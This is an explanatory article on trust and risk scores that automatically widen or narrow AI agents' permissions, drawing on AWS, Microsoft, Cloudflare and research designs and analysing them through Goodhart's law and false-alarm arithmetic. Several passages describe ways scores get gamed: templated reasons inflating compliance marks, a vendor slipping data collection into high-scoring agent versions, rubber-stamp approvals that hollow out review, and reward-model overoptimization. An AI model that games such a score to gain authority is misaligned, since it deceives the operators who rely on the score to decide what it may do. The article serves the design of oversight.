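# When behaviour scores control permissions: Goodhart's law and automatic changes of authority

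## How a behaviour score comes to control permissions

A behaviour score is a number that a system computes from records of a party's conduct to indicate how far others can trust that party. The party may be a person, a firm or an AI agent. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, for example to read a database, issue a refund or delete an account. Behaviour scores are commonly called "trust scores" or "risk scores". A high trust score counts in the party's favour, while a high risk score counts against it.

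Many organisations only monitor such scores. Some tie the score to the party's authority, meaning the set of actions it may take without asking. They pick a threshold, a score value at which permissions change. If the change happens without a further decision by anyone, the rule is a trigger. A trigger can widen authority (a promotion) or narrow it (a demotion). Lending, insurance, health care and online communities have older versions of this system, and software companies now publish designs that apply it to AI agents.

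### From conduct to permission

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a design in which an agent starts with very little authority and gains or loses authority as its score changes. It gives suggested starting values but no results from the field, so it shows how all the parts fit together but not how well they work.

The process begins with an audit entry that the software writes after every tool call. The entry contains the agent's stated reasoning, the tool and input it picked, the policy that applied, the outcome and the effect on the score. Checks before the call add signals such as whether the input contains a password or a known phrase of prompt injection (text that an attacker plants to hijack an agent's instructions). Checks after the call add others, including retries and human overrides. The software also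 inserts test cases with known correct behaviour into a small share of the agent's live traffic.

A scoring engine turns these signals into five dimensions and combines them, over a rolling window of 50 actions, into one number from 0 to 100:

score = 0.25 × accuracy + 0.20 × safety + 0.20 × consistency + 0.20 × compliance + 0.15 × efficiency

Accuracy is how often the agent completes tasks correctly. Safety covers staying within boundaries and using only permitted tools. Consistency falls when the agent's choice of tools departs from its past pattern, so it is the inverse of a drift score, a behaviour score that measures how far current conduct departs from a recorded baseline. Compliance covers giving reasons before acting and respecting guardrails. Efficiency means avoiding needless retries and waste.

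An operator deciding whether to grant an agent write access wants to know how safely the agent would use it. No log contains this target property directly, so each dimension of the score is a proxy, something measured in its place. Some proxies are closer to the target than others. Accuracy and efficiency, which together carry 40 per cent of the weight, mostly measure whether the agent is good at its job. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it, concerns this gap between proxy and target.

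A weighted average can also hide a failure in one dimension. An agent with perfect marks on four dimensions and zero for safety would score 80, well within the range that AWS labels "trusted". The pattern therefore sets a separate minimum for safety, though AWS gives no value for it, and an agent that falls below this minimum loses authority whatever its other marks. Human judgment also affects the safety score, because the share of proposed actions that operators reject limits how high it can be. If they reject 30 per cent, safety cannot exceed 70 and the overall score cannot exceed 94.

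The score then places the agent in one of four tiers:

| Tier | Score range | What the agent may do | Score needed for promotion into the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | Read and list only, with two tools visible | None: every new agent starts here |
| T2, supervised | 41–70 | Write as well; a person approves high-risk actions | 46 |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify; anomalies go to review | 76 |
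| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | Full access, with an audit only afterwards | 96 |

Promotion is slow because a new agent must go through probation even if its test results are good, and the score has to stay above the promotion value for the whole 50-action window. Each of those scores already summarises 50 actions, so, taken literally, the rule bases a promotion on almost 100 actions. Demotion is immediate when safety drops below its floor or the software detects an injection. If safety drops below its floor, the software also reinstalls the agent's last known stable version and alerts the operators.

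The last column of the table follows from a rule that promotion to a tier requires a score five points above the bottom of that tier's range, while demotion happens at the bottom itself. Engineers call this use of separate thresholds hysteresis, and it keeps an agent near the line from switching back and forth. An agent with a score of 73 stays in T3 if it is already there, but stays in T2 if it is climbing. Its permissions therefore depend on its previous tier as well as its score.

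AWS enforces the tier through a gateway that sits between the agent and its tools, outside the agent's own process. The gateway applies the current tier's rules to every call that passes through it. While the agent is on probation, a policy forbids it to write, execute or delete. Promotion removes that policy and demotion restores it. If any prohibition applies to a call, it overrides all permissions. The gateway also leaves forbidden tools off the list that the agent sees. The pattern has no step for a person to approve a change of tier, so the score triggers the change by itself.

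The cycle then repeats, with the agent acting under its new permissions and the software recording what it does. The recorded behaviour changes with the tier. An agent on probation can only read and list, so the record that first earns it write access contains no writes. At T4 the audit comes after the agent acts, so operators have little to reject beforehand, and their rejections do much less to cap the safety dimension.

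### Other ways to connect the parts

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announced open-source software that scores agents from 0 to 1000 and sorts them into five tiers. The scoring broadly resembles AWS's. According to Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a tutorial for the toolkit as of April 2026, the total combines five dimensions: policy compliance and security posture (25 per cent each), output quality (20 per cent), and resource efficiency and cooperation with other agents (15 per cent each). Each dimension is a running average instead of a score over a fixed window. The newest signal has a weight of one tenth, and all earlier signals together make up the rest. A completed task counts as full marks for both output quality and policy compliance. A failed task counts against output quality alone, because the agent may not have broken any rule.

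A new agent starts with a score of 500. Below 500 the software issues a warning, and below 300 it automatically marks the agent as revoked and runs any code the operator has attached to that event. A separate monitor uses unweighted counts. For example, twenty failures in a row put an agent in quarantine, which ends automatically after 15 minutes. An optional component also applies part of an agent's penalty to other agents. In the tutorial's example, a violation that lowers one agent's score by 50 points lowers the score of another agent that has worked with it by 7.5, so part of a score may reflect another agent's conduct.

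Where to place the thresholds is a matter of choice, and they differ even between the toolkit's own documents. Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide*, as it stood in June 2026, has four dimensions with different weights, and its tier boundaries differ from the tutorial's. An agent with a score of 450 is in the "standard" tier in the tutorial, which is the normal tier for newcomers. In the guide the same agent is "probationary", and the guide recommends automatically restricting it to reading, alerting its owner and requiring a manual review within 24 hours. Below 300, the guide recommends suspending all the agent's operations. It also lists thresholds for individual permissions in three settings. To deploy software, an agent needs 800 points in a regulated industry, 700 in an ordinary enterprise and 500 in an experimental setting.

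Human employees have scores too. Cloudflare's *Risk score*, the documentation for a network-security product, describes how each user in a customer's organisation is rated Low, Medium or High risk. All the behaviours that can affect the score are off by default, and administrators choose which ones count. One is "impossible travel", meaning successful logins from two places too far apart for the time between them. Others concern the employee's machine, such as a poor security rating from another vendor's software. The score equals the highest risk level of any behaviour the user has triggered, so a year of good conduct does not offset one High event. An administrator can write a rule that keeps High-risk users out of an application, and can reset a user's score by hand.

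Restricting access automatically saves time. Bartolomeo, Kagan and Samborski describe the older routine at companies in *Stop reacting to breaches and start preventing them with User Risk Scoring*. An analyst noticed a suspicious user and then had to end the user's sessions or move the account to a restricted group, while an intruder might already be working through the network. Cloudflare's rule can cut off access in the middle of a session without human action, but access returns automatically only after an investigator has cleared the user.

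Sato (2026), in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, gives people a larger role. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols. Sato submitted it as an individual, and it is not a standard. Under the draft, software keeps five scores between 0 and 1 for each agent: whether its stated confidence matches results, whether it asks for help at the right moments, whether it finishes what it starts, whether it avoids actions it later has to reverse, and whether it adapts after a refusal. There is also a weighted average of the five, but Sato does not allow any automatic change of authority to be based on that average alone.

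Under the draft, a person must approve every promotion, and operators cannot switch that requirement off. The software may recommend a promotion only when all five scores clear their thresholds, each rests on at least 20 sessions, none is declining and no strongly negative event has occurred in the past 30 days. The rules for demotion are looser, because operators may let the software make the least urgent class of reductions without approval, though more urgent ones must wait for it. This is the reverse of the AWS pattern, where the most serious signals bring the fastest demotion. It is also hard to reconcile with the draft's introduction, which allows operators to automate reductions that follow strongly negative signals.

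Access can also widen without a person approving the change. A human sets the outer limits of an agent's authority in a credential called a mandate, and within those limits the score can allow or block particular actions. In one of Sato's examples, an agent may read health data attached to a booking only if its self-assessment score is at least 0.75 and its judgment score is at least 0.70. Nobody approves the change when an agent reaches those values, so the scores act as a trigger within the limits a person has set.

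### What is and is not a trigger

Suppose an agent asks to delete a customer's account. A fixed prohibition blocks that request for every agent, however good its record. With a trigger, whether the request is allowed depends on the agent's history. AWS's block on known injection phrases is a fixed prohibition because it applies in every tier. The same phrase also lowers the agent's score and reduces its authority, so a single event can lead to both a block and a demotion.

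An alert notifies someone that a score has changed but does not change the agent's authority. Microsoft's warning below 500 is an alert, and the revocation below 300 is a trigger, although both depend on the same score. A feature's name does not always show which kind it is. Microsoft (2026) lets operators choose how the software responds when an agent attempts something outside its declared plan. The software can log the attempt, deny it, or apply a "soft-block", which allows the action but lowers the trust score and sends an alert. A soft-block takes away authority only if the lower score then crosses a threshold set elsewhere.

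An advisory score goes to a person, who then decides. Under Sato's draft, whenever an agent refers a decision to a human, that person receives a summary of the agent's scores. The human may approve the action of an agent with poor scores or stop one with excellent scores, and can weigh the scores against other evidence, such as what the agent proposes to do and why.

An advisory score works like a trigger when a reviewer approves every recommendation without checking the records, which is common. For example, a system might recommend a promotion whenever an agent's score passes 76 and require a manager to confirm it. The manager confirms every recommendation within seconds and opens none of the records. The score is still formally advisory, because she could refuse, but her approval depends only on the score. If two agents have the same passing score, and one has a spotless log while the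 other's contains an alarming entry, both are promoted, as they would be under an automatic trigger set at 76.

The manager's click still leaves a named person to hold responsible, and she might start reading tomorrow. But it also puts a human approval in the log, which an auditor could easily mistake for review. AWS writes in its guidance on human sign-off that a standing approval for all future operations of a given type, with no limit on their details, effectively removes human oversight of that type. Approving each item without reading it has the same effect.

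It is hard to tell from the outside whether a manager is reviewing recommendations or just approving them. A perfect approval rate could come from a manager who reads nothing, or from a careful one whose system makes only sound recommendations. Fast approval is ambiguous too. In Sato's draft, when an agent refers a decision to a person and the person approves it within 30 seconds (the default setting), the software treats the matter as trivial and marks the agent down slightly for having asked. But the person may have approved it without reading it, in which case the agent has lost points for a sensible question. The better test is whether the manager would have decided differently if a different record had produced the same score. If not, the arrangement is a trigger, even if the organisation chart shows the manager making the decision.

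Whether a person should make these decisions is a separate question, and the answer depends on what happens to a score once it controls permissions. These scores start out as evidence about how a party behaves. A wrong score on a dashboard misleads whoever reads it, but one that automatically changes permissions either takes them from a safe party (a false alarm) or leaves them with an unsafe one (a miss). The party, or whoever builds it and profits from its work, also gains a reason to raise the score without making the party any safer. Each change of permissions then alters the behaviour that the next score measures.

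## Goodhart's law applied to a permission threshold

The idea that a score becomes worse evidence once it controls something comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each bank had several monetary aggregates, or ways of counting the money in an economy, to choose from, and it picked the one that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of the relationships between these aggregates and income had broken down, and the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdowns seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, he proposed the general rule that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

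In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls his original remark a throwaway line based on limited observation. The oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed the relationships between money and the economy anyway, so the contrast between monetary aggregates within one country is better evidence than the breakdown of those relationships. A Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, describes a 1985 comparison of developed economies with a similar result. In each country, the aggregate that the authorities targeted had a different relationship with the economy from the aggregates they did not target.

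The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim about social statistics, possibly before Goodhart. He wrote that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). In one of his examples, American police were under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved, so a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved crimes, perhaps including some he had not committed.

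The best-known version of Goodhart's law is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paraphrase in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper on auditing in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

These statements make different claims. Suppose a company gives write access to every agent that scores above 76. Goodhart's wording implies that the rate of incidents at a given score will tend to move away from its old value, whether or not anyone cheats. Campbell claims that the pressure grows as more permissions depend on the score. He adds that the work itself is harmed, as when an agent's builder stops it from asking for help because each request lowers its score. Strathern's sentence contains neither "tend" nor "more", and read literally, it implies that the score stops being a good measure on the day the company adopts the rule. Goodhart did not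 go that far. *goodhart as epistemologist* points out that he was not arguing against targets in general, and could hardly have done so in his job at the Bank of England.

The economist Robert Lucas published a more systematic version of the point in 1976. Forecasters had estimated how people behaved under existing policies and used the estimates to predict the effects of new ones. But people's choices depend partly on the policy, so a new policy can change the relationships on which the forecast rests. Economists call this the Lucas critique, and Goodhart says his own law contains the core of it. He also thinks his law is somewhat more general, because authorities that set a target want to show that they have met it, and so may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by others. An operator who has promised that agents will soon work unsupervised has the same incentive. Because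 rejections cap the safety mark in AWS's design, that operator can raise an agent's score by rejecting less.

### Four ways the link can break

Goodhart's remark does not explain why a regularity collapses, but Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. Their basic model has the form of a permission threshold. A regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, so it picks a cut-off c and permits only cases where M is at least c. Here M is the behaviour score and G is the target property, or trustworthiness for short.

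**Regressional.** A threshold selects for luck as well as for trustworthiness. Suppose the score equals trustworthiness plus noise, where noise covers everything else that moves the score, such as a run of easy tasks. Measure each from its average, and let both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a variance of 1. The expected trustworthiness of a party with score s is then

E[G | M = s] = s × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)) = s / 2

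For a party that scores 2 units above the mean, the best estimate is therefore that its trustworthiness is 1 unit above the mean and the other unit is luck. If the company sets its threshold at 2, about 8 per cent of parties pass. Their average score is 2.64 and their average trustworthiness is 1.32, so the scores overstate the promoted group's trustworthiness even though nobody has gamed them. Of the parties that score exactly 2, only about 8 per cent have a trustworthiness of 2 or more, and another 8 per cent are less trustworthy than the average party.

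The threshold is still useful. The parties that fail average 0.11 below the mean in trustworthiness, far below those that pass, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that selecting on a noisy measure raises the expected value of the goal. An operator who knows how noisy the score is can also correct for it. If she wants an expected trustworthiness of 2 from a party at the threshold, she can set the threshold at 4. But only about one party in 430 would reach that, compared with one in 13 at a threshold of 2. Averaging the score over more tasks prevents fewer promotions than raising the threshold. If she halves the variance of the noise this way, a score of 2 implies an expected trustworthiness of 1.33 instead of 1.

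The same arithmetic applies to Goodhart's own evidence. The central banks chose whichever aggregate had the steadiest record, and part of that steadiness was probably luck, so it was likely to decline somewhat even if no one reacted to the targets. Luck alone could explain why the chosen aggregates became only as steady as the others, but not why they became less steady than the others.

In **extremal** Goodhart, selection can push cases into a range where the proxy works differently. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. The problem also arises when someone fits a simple formula to ordinary cases and then uses it on extreme ones. Suppose a company studies agents with consistency scores between 50 and 80 and finds that the steadier ones make fewer mistakes. It then requires a score of 96 for full autonomy. Some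 agents reach 96 by using the same tools in the same order for every task, including tasks that call for something else. The company could not have seen this in its data, because the study included no such agents.

In **causal Goodhart**, the regulator's own action breaks the link between proxy and goal. Suppose careful agents used to give reasons for their actions more often than careless ones, and so earned higher compliance marks in AWS's formula. The operator then adds a template that makes every agent write a reason, which raises a careless agent's compliance mark from 60 to 100. Compliance has a weight of 20 per cent, so the agent's overall score rises by 8 points, say from 70 to 78. That is enough for promotion to the "trusted" tier, even though the agent is no more careful than before.

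Training a language model can produce a similar failure. Developers often train the model to score highly on a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which informative answers tend to be longer and better, so the reward model learns to favour length. Selecting for high predicted ratings then produces longer answers that are no better.

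In the **adversarial** form, another party with its own goals can exploit the rule. Manheim and Garrabrant show that it may be able to do this without changing the score of any particular case. Imagine a vendor that offers many versions of an agent and wants customers to use the ones that send it data. It adds data collection only to versions that already keep very tidy logs, because it knows that tidy logs raise the score. The customer's threshold then promotes the tidy versions, which include the ones that collect data. This vendor had its own aims from the start, but the authority that comes with a high score can also create a motive to exploit the rule.

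*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes this mechanism as unlikely to appear in its experiments, because the 2022 models it tested were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose. It warns that its results might not hold for more capable models.

### When a higher threshold makes things worse

In the worked example, a higher threshold always selects parties that are more trustworthy, but this depends on the distribution of the noise. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the same model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal, and ξ is the noise, or the gap between them. They examine how the correlation between M and G among the top scorers changes as the threshold rises. In the weak form of the law, the correlation falls to zero and pushing the measure further is useless, while in the strong form it becomes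 negative and pushing further damages the goal.

Most of their results assume that the gap is independent of the goal. The outcome then depends on how common very large gaps are. Under a normal distribution, gaps many times the usual size practically never occur. The correlation goes to zero extremely slowly, and the expected goal keeps rising. Under a power law, very large gaps are rare but common enough to matter. If the goal has an upper limit, its expected value first rises with the threshold and then drops sharply, until at extreme thresholds the selected parties are no better than a random draw.

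When the gap between an agent's score and its trustworthiness follows a power law, agents that pass the threshold tend to overshoot it, and they overshoot by more when they needed a larger gap to pass. Suppose trustworthiness runs from 0 to 1, the threshold is 4, and the density of gaps falls with the fifth power of their size. Agents with a trustworthiness of 1 need a gap of at least 3 to pass, and those that pass score 5 on average. Agents with a trustworthiness of 0 need a gap of at least 4, and those that pass score 5.33 on average. Among agents that pass the threshold, the least trustworthy therefore have the highest average score.

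El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate rough limits on how selective a rule can be. If score and goal have a correlation of 0.9 across the whole population and the gap between them has a heavy tail, picking fewer than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14 per cent, and picking only the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Their formula for a normally distributed gap gives much looser limits, about 12 per cent at a correlation of 0.9 and roughly two in a hundred billion at 0.99. An operator who knows only the correlation therefore does not know how high the threshold can safely go.

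Even when a score cannot exceed 100, the gap between it and the goal can be huge, because a party can be far worse than its score and the damage an agent could do with write access has no such limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that a long tail of very bad outcomes may matter more than the shape of the measure. They call this speculative, since the gap and the goal would then probably not be independent.

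They also construct a case that would pass an ordinary validation, one that checks only the gap's average and spread. The gap averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, yet the expected goal falls without limit as the threshold rises, because the largest gaps are most common among the worst cases.

Their small simulation compares 100,000 versions of a program that recommends content to a user. The measure underestimates how much the recommendations change the user's tastes. The measure and the goal correlate at 0.8 across all versions, but the version that scores highest on the measure scores only 986 on the goal, where the highest score is 56,539.

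A strict threshold works better than a lenient one if the goal has a sufficiently thicker tail than the gap. The correlation between goal and score among top scorers then rises towards 1 as the threshold rises, so an outstanding score usually belongs to an outstanding party.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and revise the categories. They call the law benign when the correlation vanishes but the goal still rises to its maximum, as happens with normal distributions when the goal varies more than the gap. They call it weak when the expected goal stays below some ceiling short of its maximum, and strong when the expected goal falls to its minimum.

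When the goal and the gap are normally distributed, the factor of one half from the worked example becomes (a + c) / (a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the gap and c is the covariance between them. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the factor is 0.67 if the goal and the gap are unrelated. It falls to 0.62 if c is 0.3, which means the best parties' scores tend to be inflated. It rises to 0.78 if c is −0.3, as might happen if careful agents lose efficiency points for double-checking their work.

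In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example, a lighter tail does more harm, which is the opposite of what the 2024 results would suggest. Large gaps occur mainly where the goal is low, and the expected goal shrinks roughly as (η/m)^(b−1). Here m is the threshold, η is the smallest possible gap, and b now describes the tail's shape, with a higher b meaning a lighter tail. With η = 1 and a threshold of 10, the expected goal is about 0.01 if b is 3 and about 0.001 if b is 4. An operator would therefore need to know which parties the score overrates, as well as how often it is badly wrong.

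### Does the old validation still count?

Companies often have some evidence that a score works before they let it control permissions. The central argument against relying on that evidence has three premises:

1. The company validated the score when little depended on it.
2. Attaching authority to the score changes which parties get through and what they do.
3. A validation supports a new use only if the parties and their behaviour resemble those in the original study.

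If all three hold, the old validation does not cover the new use.

A company that compared dashboard scores with incidents for six months validated the scores when little depended on them. Another company may have let the score trigger permission changes for a year and checked incidents during that time. Its evidence comes from the conditions in which the score is used, so the Goodhart argument doesn't apply until the company raises the stakes. Operators who adopt AWS's suggested weights and thresholds unchanged are starting with a guess and have no validation for higher stakes to undermine.

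Selecting parties with a threshold does less damage by itself than it seems to, because it does not change what a given score means. In the worked example, expected trustworthiness is half the score both before and after the company introduces the threshold. The correlation between score and trustworthiness does fall, from 0.71 in the whole population to 0.37 among those who pass a threshold of 2. A company that quotes 0.71 for its promoted agents will overestimate how well the score ranks them. But if its validation recorded how often parties at each score level caused harm, those figures already include the regression effect, and the company can keep using them.

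A bigger problem is that once a good score can earn write access, vendors may submit agents they would never have offered for read-only work. The company has no history for those agents, and its figures from earlier agents may not apply to them.

An agent that learns nothing after deployment and receives no information about its score cannot adjust to the rule, but the people who configure it can. Suppose an engineer writes ten sets of instructions for an agent, scores each version once and deploys the winner. If all ten are equally trustworthy and the noise is the same as in the worked example, the winner will on average score about 1.5 units above a typical version through luck alone. The engineer may sincerely believe she has found a safer version. Scoring the winner again on fresh tasks would remove most of this apparent advantage, but not the effects of deliberate gaming or of changes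 in conduct that come with the new permissions.

The premise about resemblance is sound, but resemblance comes in degrees. Old evidence about agents with scores between 60 and 80 is quite useful for judging a new threshold at 75, but of very little use for one at 96. It also loses more value if the operator has changed how agents earn points than if the operator has only started to act on the score. The argument is therefore weak where selection on noise is the only problem, and strongest where people have changed how the score is produced.

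### Proxies that hold up under pressure

The main objection is that many proxies keep working after people start to aim at them. If a pool requires swimmers to complete 200 metres before they may use the deep end, the measure becomes a target, but the test still works because the only practical way to pass is to swim, and people who practise for it become safer. Some parts of an agent's score are like this. If an agent cannot recognise the test cases that AWS's design mixes into live traffic, the reliable way to do better on them is to handle such cases correctly. By contrast, an agent can easily write a reason for an action, whether or not that reason influenced what it did.

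The objection is right, so Strathern's sentence is not a universal law. The results on tails also support the objection, since they include cases where the measure stays excellent under the strictest selection. But the objection applies only under certain conditions.

The reliability of a score depends partly on the value of the permission it controls. If faking a good record costs a vendor $1,000, the vendor has no reason to do it for a permission worth $300, but does if the next tier is worth $5,000. The same score can therefore be reliable at one threshold but not at the next, and a company that keeps adding permissions to a score that has worked so far may not notice when faking it becomes profitable.

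An agent can also gain permissions through a real improvement that may not make it any safer with them. Suppose an agent gets better at its job, and its accuracy and efficiency marks in AWS's formula both rise from 70 to 100. Its overall score rises by 12 points, which could take it from 70 to 82 and so from supervised writing to the "trusted" tier. Greater competence probably reduces some kinds of harm, such as accidental deletions. But it does little to stop an agent from following a malicious instruction hidden in an email, and a more competent agent may carry out that instruction more effectively.

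A score may still work once it controls permissions, but its success as an advisory score is not enough to establish that it will. The operator needs new evidence from after the change. The most direct check is to compare how often parties with the same score cause harm before and after the rule takes effect. If the rates match, the earlier validation still holds, at least for the permissions and stakes so far.

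That comparison is impossible for some permissions. If no agent could write before the threshold existed, there is no earlier rate of harmful writes to compare with. An operator who promotes an agent out of AWS's read-only probation assumes that agents which read safely will also write safely. Even an accurate record of reads cannot test that assumption.

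## False alarms and missed dangers when nobody is cheating

A behaviour score can produce false alarms and misses even if nobody tries to influence it. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, and attackers have taken control of 10 of them. The company's detector catches 99 per cent of compromised agents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. A trigger then removes write access from every flagged agent.

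On average, the detector flags 9.9 of the 10 compromised agents and 99.9 of the 9,990 safe ones. Only about 9 per cent of the agents that lose write access are therefore compromised:

P(compromised | flagged) = 9.9 / (9.9 + 99.9) ≈ 0.09

Safe agents are so common that 1 per cent of them outnumber almost all the compromised ones by ten to one. The result depends on the base rate, which is the share of the whole population that is in fact unsafe. With 10,000 agents, the same detector gives very different results at other base rates:

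| Base rate | Compromised agents flagged | Safe agents flagged | Share of flagged agents that are compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 990 | 90 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 1% |

A company can easily overlook this when it tests a detector. If half of its test cases are attacks, 99 per cent of the flags in the test will be correct, but only 9 per cent will be correct once the detector runs on the company's real agents. A detector that caught all 10 compromised agents would raise the share of correct flags only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent, while one that made a tenth as many false alarms would raise it to about 50 per cent.

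The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this arithmetic to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day and 20 true ones. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of such detectors more than missed intrusions do. Single actions are harder to judge than whole agents for the same reason. Most of what a compromised agent does is ordinary, so harmful actions are a smaller share of all actions than compromised agents are of all agents.

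The flags in the first example are still a good reason to investigate an agent. A flagged agent is about 90 times as likely to be compromised as an average agent, and only about one in 99,000 unflagged agents is compromised. Whether a flag also justifies taking away an agent's permissions depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

### Repeated checks

A trigger normally checks each agent many times, and each check can raise a false alarm. If the chance is 1 per cent each time and the checks are independent, a safe agent has a 74 per cent chance (0.99³⁰) of passing 30 checks without a false alarm. The other 26 per cent of safe agents lose permissions at least once. In the company with 10,000 agents, that means restricting about 2,600 safe agents to catch 10 compromised ones. After 100 checks, 63 per cent of safe agents have lost permissions at least once.

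To keep the chance of any false alarm over 30 checks at 1 per cent, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 3,000 per check. It could achieve this by raising the threshold for flagging an agent, but the detector would then usually miss more compromised agents.

Real checks are rarely independent. In AWS's design, two consecutive scores share 49 of their 50 actions. One odd action can lower 50 scores in a row, causing one long false alarm instead of 50 separate ones, so the 26 per cent figure would be too high for 30 consecutive scores. False alarms can also fall repeatedly on the same agents. An agent that closes the accounts at the end of each month, for example, may trigger one every time. Fewer than 26 per cent of safe agents would then lose permissions, but those that did would lose them more often. The average is still 0.3 false alarms per agent in both cases.

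### How little a clean record proves

Operators often promote an agent because it has made no mistakes so far. Suppose an agent completes n actions without a failure. The highest failure rate p that is still consistent with this record at 95 per cent confidence solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n

| Actions without a failure | Highest failure rate still consistent with the record |
|---|---|
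| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 50 actions in AWS's window can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 6 per cent. An agent that fails once in every 100 actions has a 61 per cent chance of completing 50 without a failure. If it then performs 1,000 writes a day, about ten will fail. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, an operator needs about 3,000 actions with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

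Microsoft's calibration guide measures compliance over a longer window than AWS does, using the last 1,000 actions or the last seven days, whichever covers more. A thousand actions without a violation would support an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the violation rate.

These bounds assume that the software records every failure, that failures are independent and that future tasks resemble past ones. They also leave out anything else the operator knows. If the same model with the same instructions has already performed a million similar actions safely for other customers, an operator can reasonably trust a new copy after fifty. But that confidence comes from the million actions, which a trigger based only on the new agent's score does not count.

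Some software needs even less evidence. *reward_support.rs*, a file in the Rust-language version of Microsoft's toolkit, averages only the dimensions for which it has received a signal. Suppose the only signal about a new agent is that customers accept its output. The agent's quality mark starts at 50, and each acceptance moves it a tenth of the remaining distance to 100. After 16 acceptances the mark is 90.7 and the total score is 907, which puts the agent in the top tier, "verified partner". Sixteen successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 17 per cent, and the score includes no information about the agent's security.

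### What one false alarm costs in AgentCap

The length of a restriction matters as much as the number of false alarms. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a gate that checks every tool call an agent makes against a written policy. Each agent has a trust score t between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.8. A normal call closes 1 per cent of the gap between the score and 1, and an anomaly removes 30 per cent of the score:

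after a normal call: t′ = t + 0.01 × (1 − t)

after an anomaly: t′ = 0.7 × t

An anomaly is either a call that the gate refuses or a completed call that the surrounding software labels anomalous. Three anomalies in a row take a new agent's score to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses write permissions after the second, and after the third the software revokes all its permissions and isolates it.

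In Suresh and Gao's sample policy for a bank, an agent may send money only if its trust is at least 0.8, so a new agent starts exactly at the limit. One false alarm takes it to 0.56, which is 0.44 below 1. Each normal call multiplies that gap by 0.99, and the agent can make payments again once the gap has shrunk to 0.20:

0.44 × 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.20, so n = 79

A long record gives little protection. Even an agent with a perfect score of 1 would fall to 0.7 after one false alarm and would need 41 clean calls before it could pay a bill.

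Another false alarm may well come first. If the software wrongly flags 3 per cent of calls, a safe agent has only a 9 per cent chance of making 79 clean calls in a row. If p is the false-alarm rate and no threshold intervenes, the average trust of safe agents settles at

0.01(1 − p) / [0.01(1 − p) + 0.3p]

The average is 0.52 when p is 3 per cent and 0.77 when p is 1 per cent. To keep it at the 0.8 needed for payments, the software could wrongly flag no more than about one call in 120. In practice the thresholds would take effect, and with a constant false-alarm rate a safe agent that ran for long enough would end up isolated.

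The gate's own refusals can speed this up, because it can refuse a request when an agent's trust score is too low, and each refusal counts as an anomaly. Read literally, the rules lower an agent's score from 0.56 to 0.39 when it tries to make a legitimate payment, and to 0.27 when it tries again. One false alarm and two ordinary payment requests would then be enough to isolate it.

Suresh and Gao tested 23 settings of the rule, changing one value at a time: the starting score, the loss after an anomaly, the recovery rate or one of the two thresholds. Isolating the agent took between 1 and 10 anomalies, depending on the setting. Each trial also included one legitimate request, which the gate always allowed. In the trials with a starting score of 0.6 or 0.7, that request cannot have been one that requires a trust score of 0.8, such as a payment under the sample policy.

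The test did not vary the false-alarm rate or measure how long a safe agent takes to recover. All four recovery rates gave the same result, three anomalies, as expected if no normal calls came between the anomalies. But the recovery rate largely determines how long a safe agent's score stays low after a false alarm. An agent with a score of 0.56 would need 16 clean calls to get back to 0.8 at the fastest rate tested and 158 at the slowest.

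Most of AgentCap's protection comes from checks that do not use the score, such as whether the recipient of a payment appears in a trusted source. With the model GPT-5.4, the whole system cut successful attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 33 per cent to zero. Across two benchmarks and two models, it also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed when there was no attack by between 3 and 12 percentage points. Suresh and Gao attribute this to refusals by the gate. They do not give a false-alarm rate per call, but the lost tasks suggest that it is above zero, and each refusal also lowers an agent's trust.

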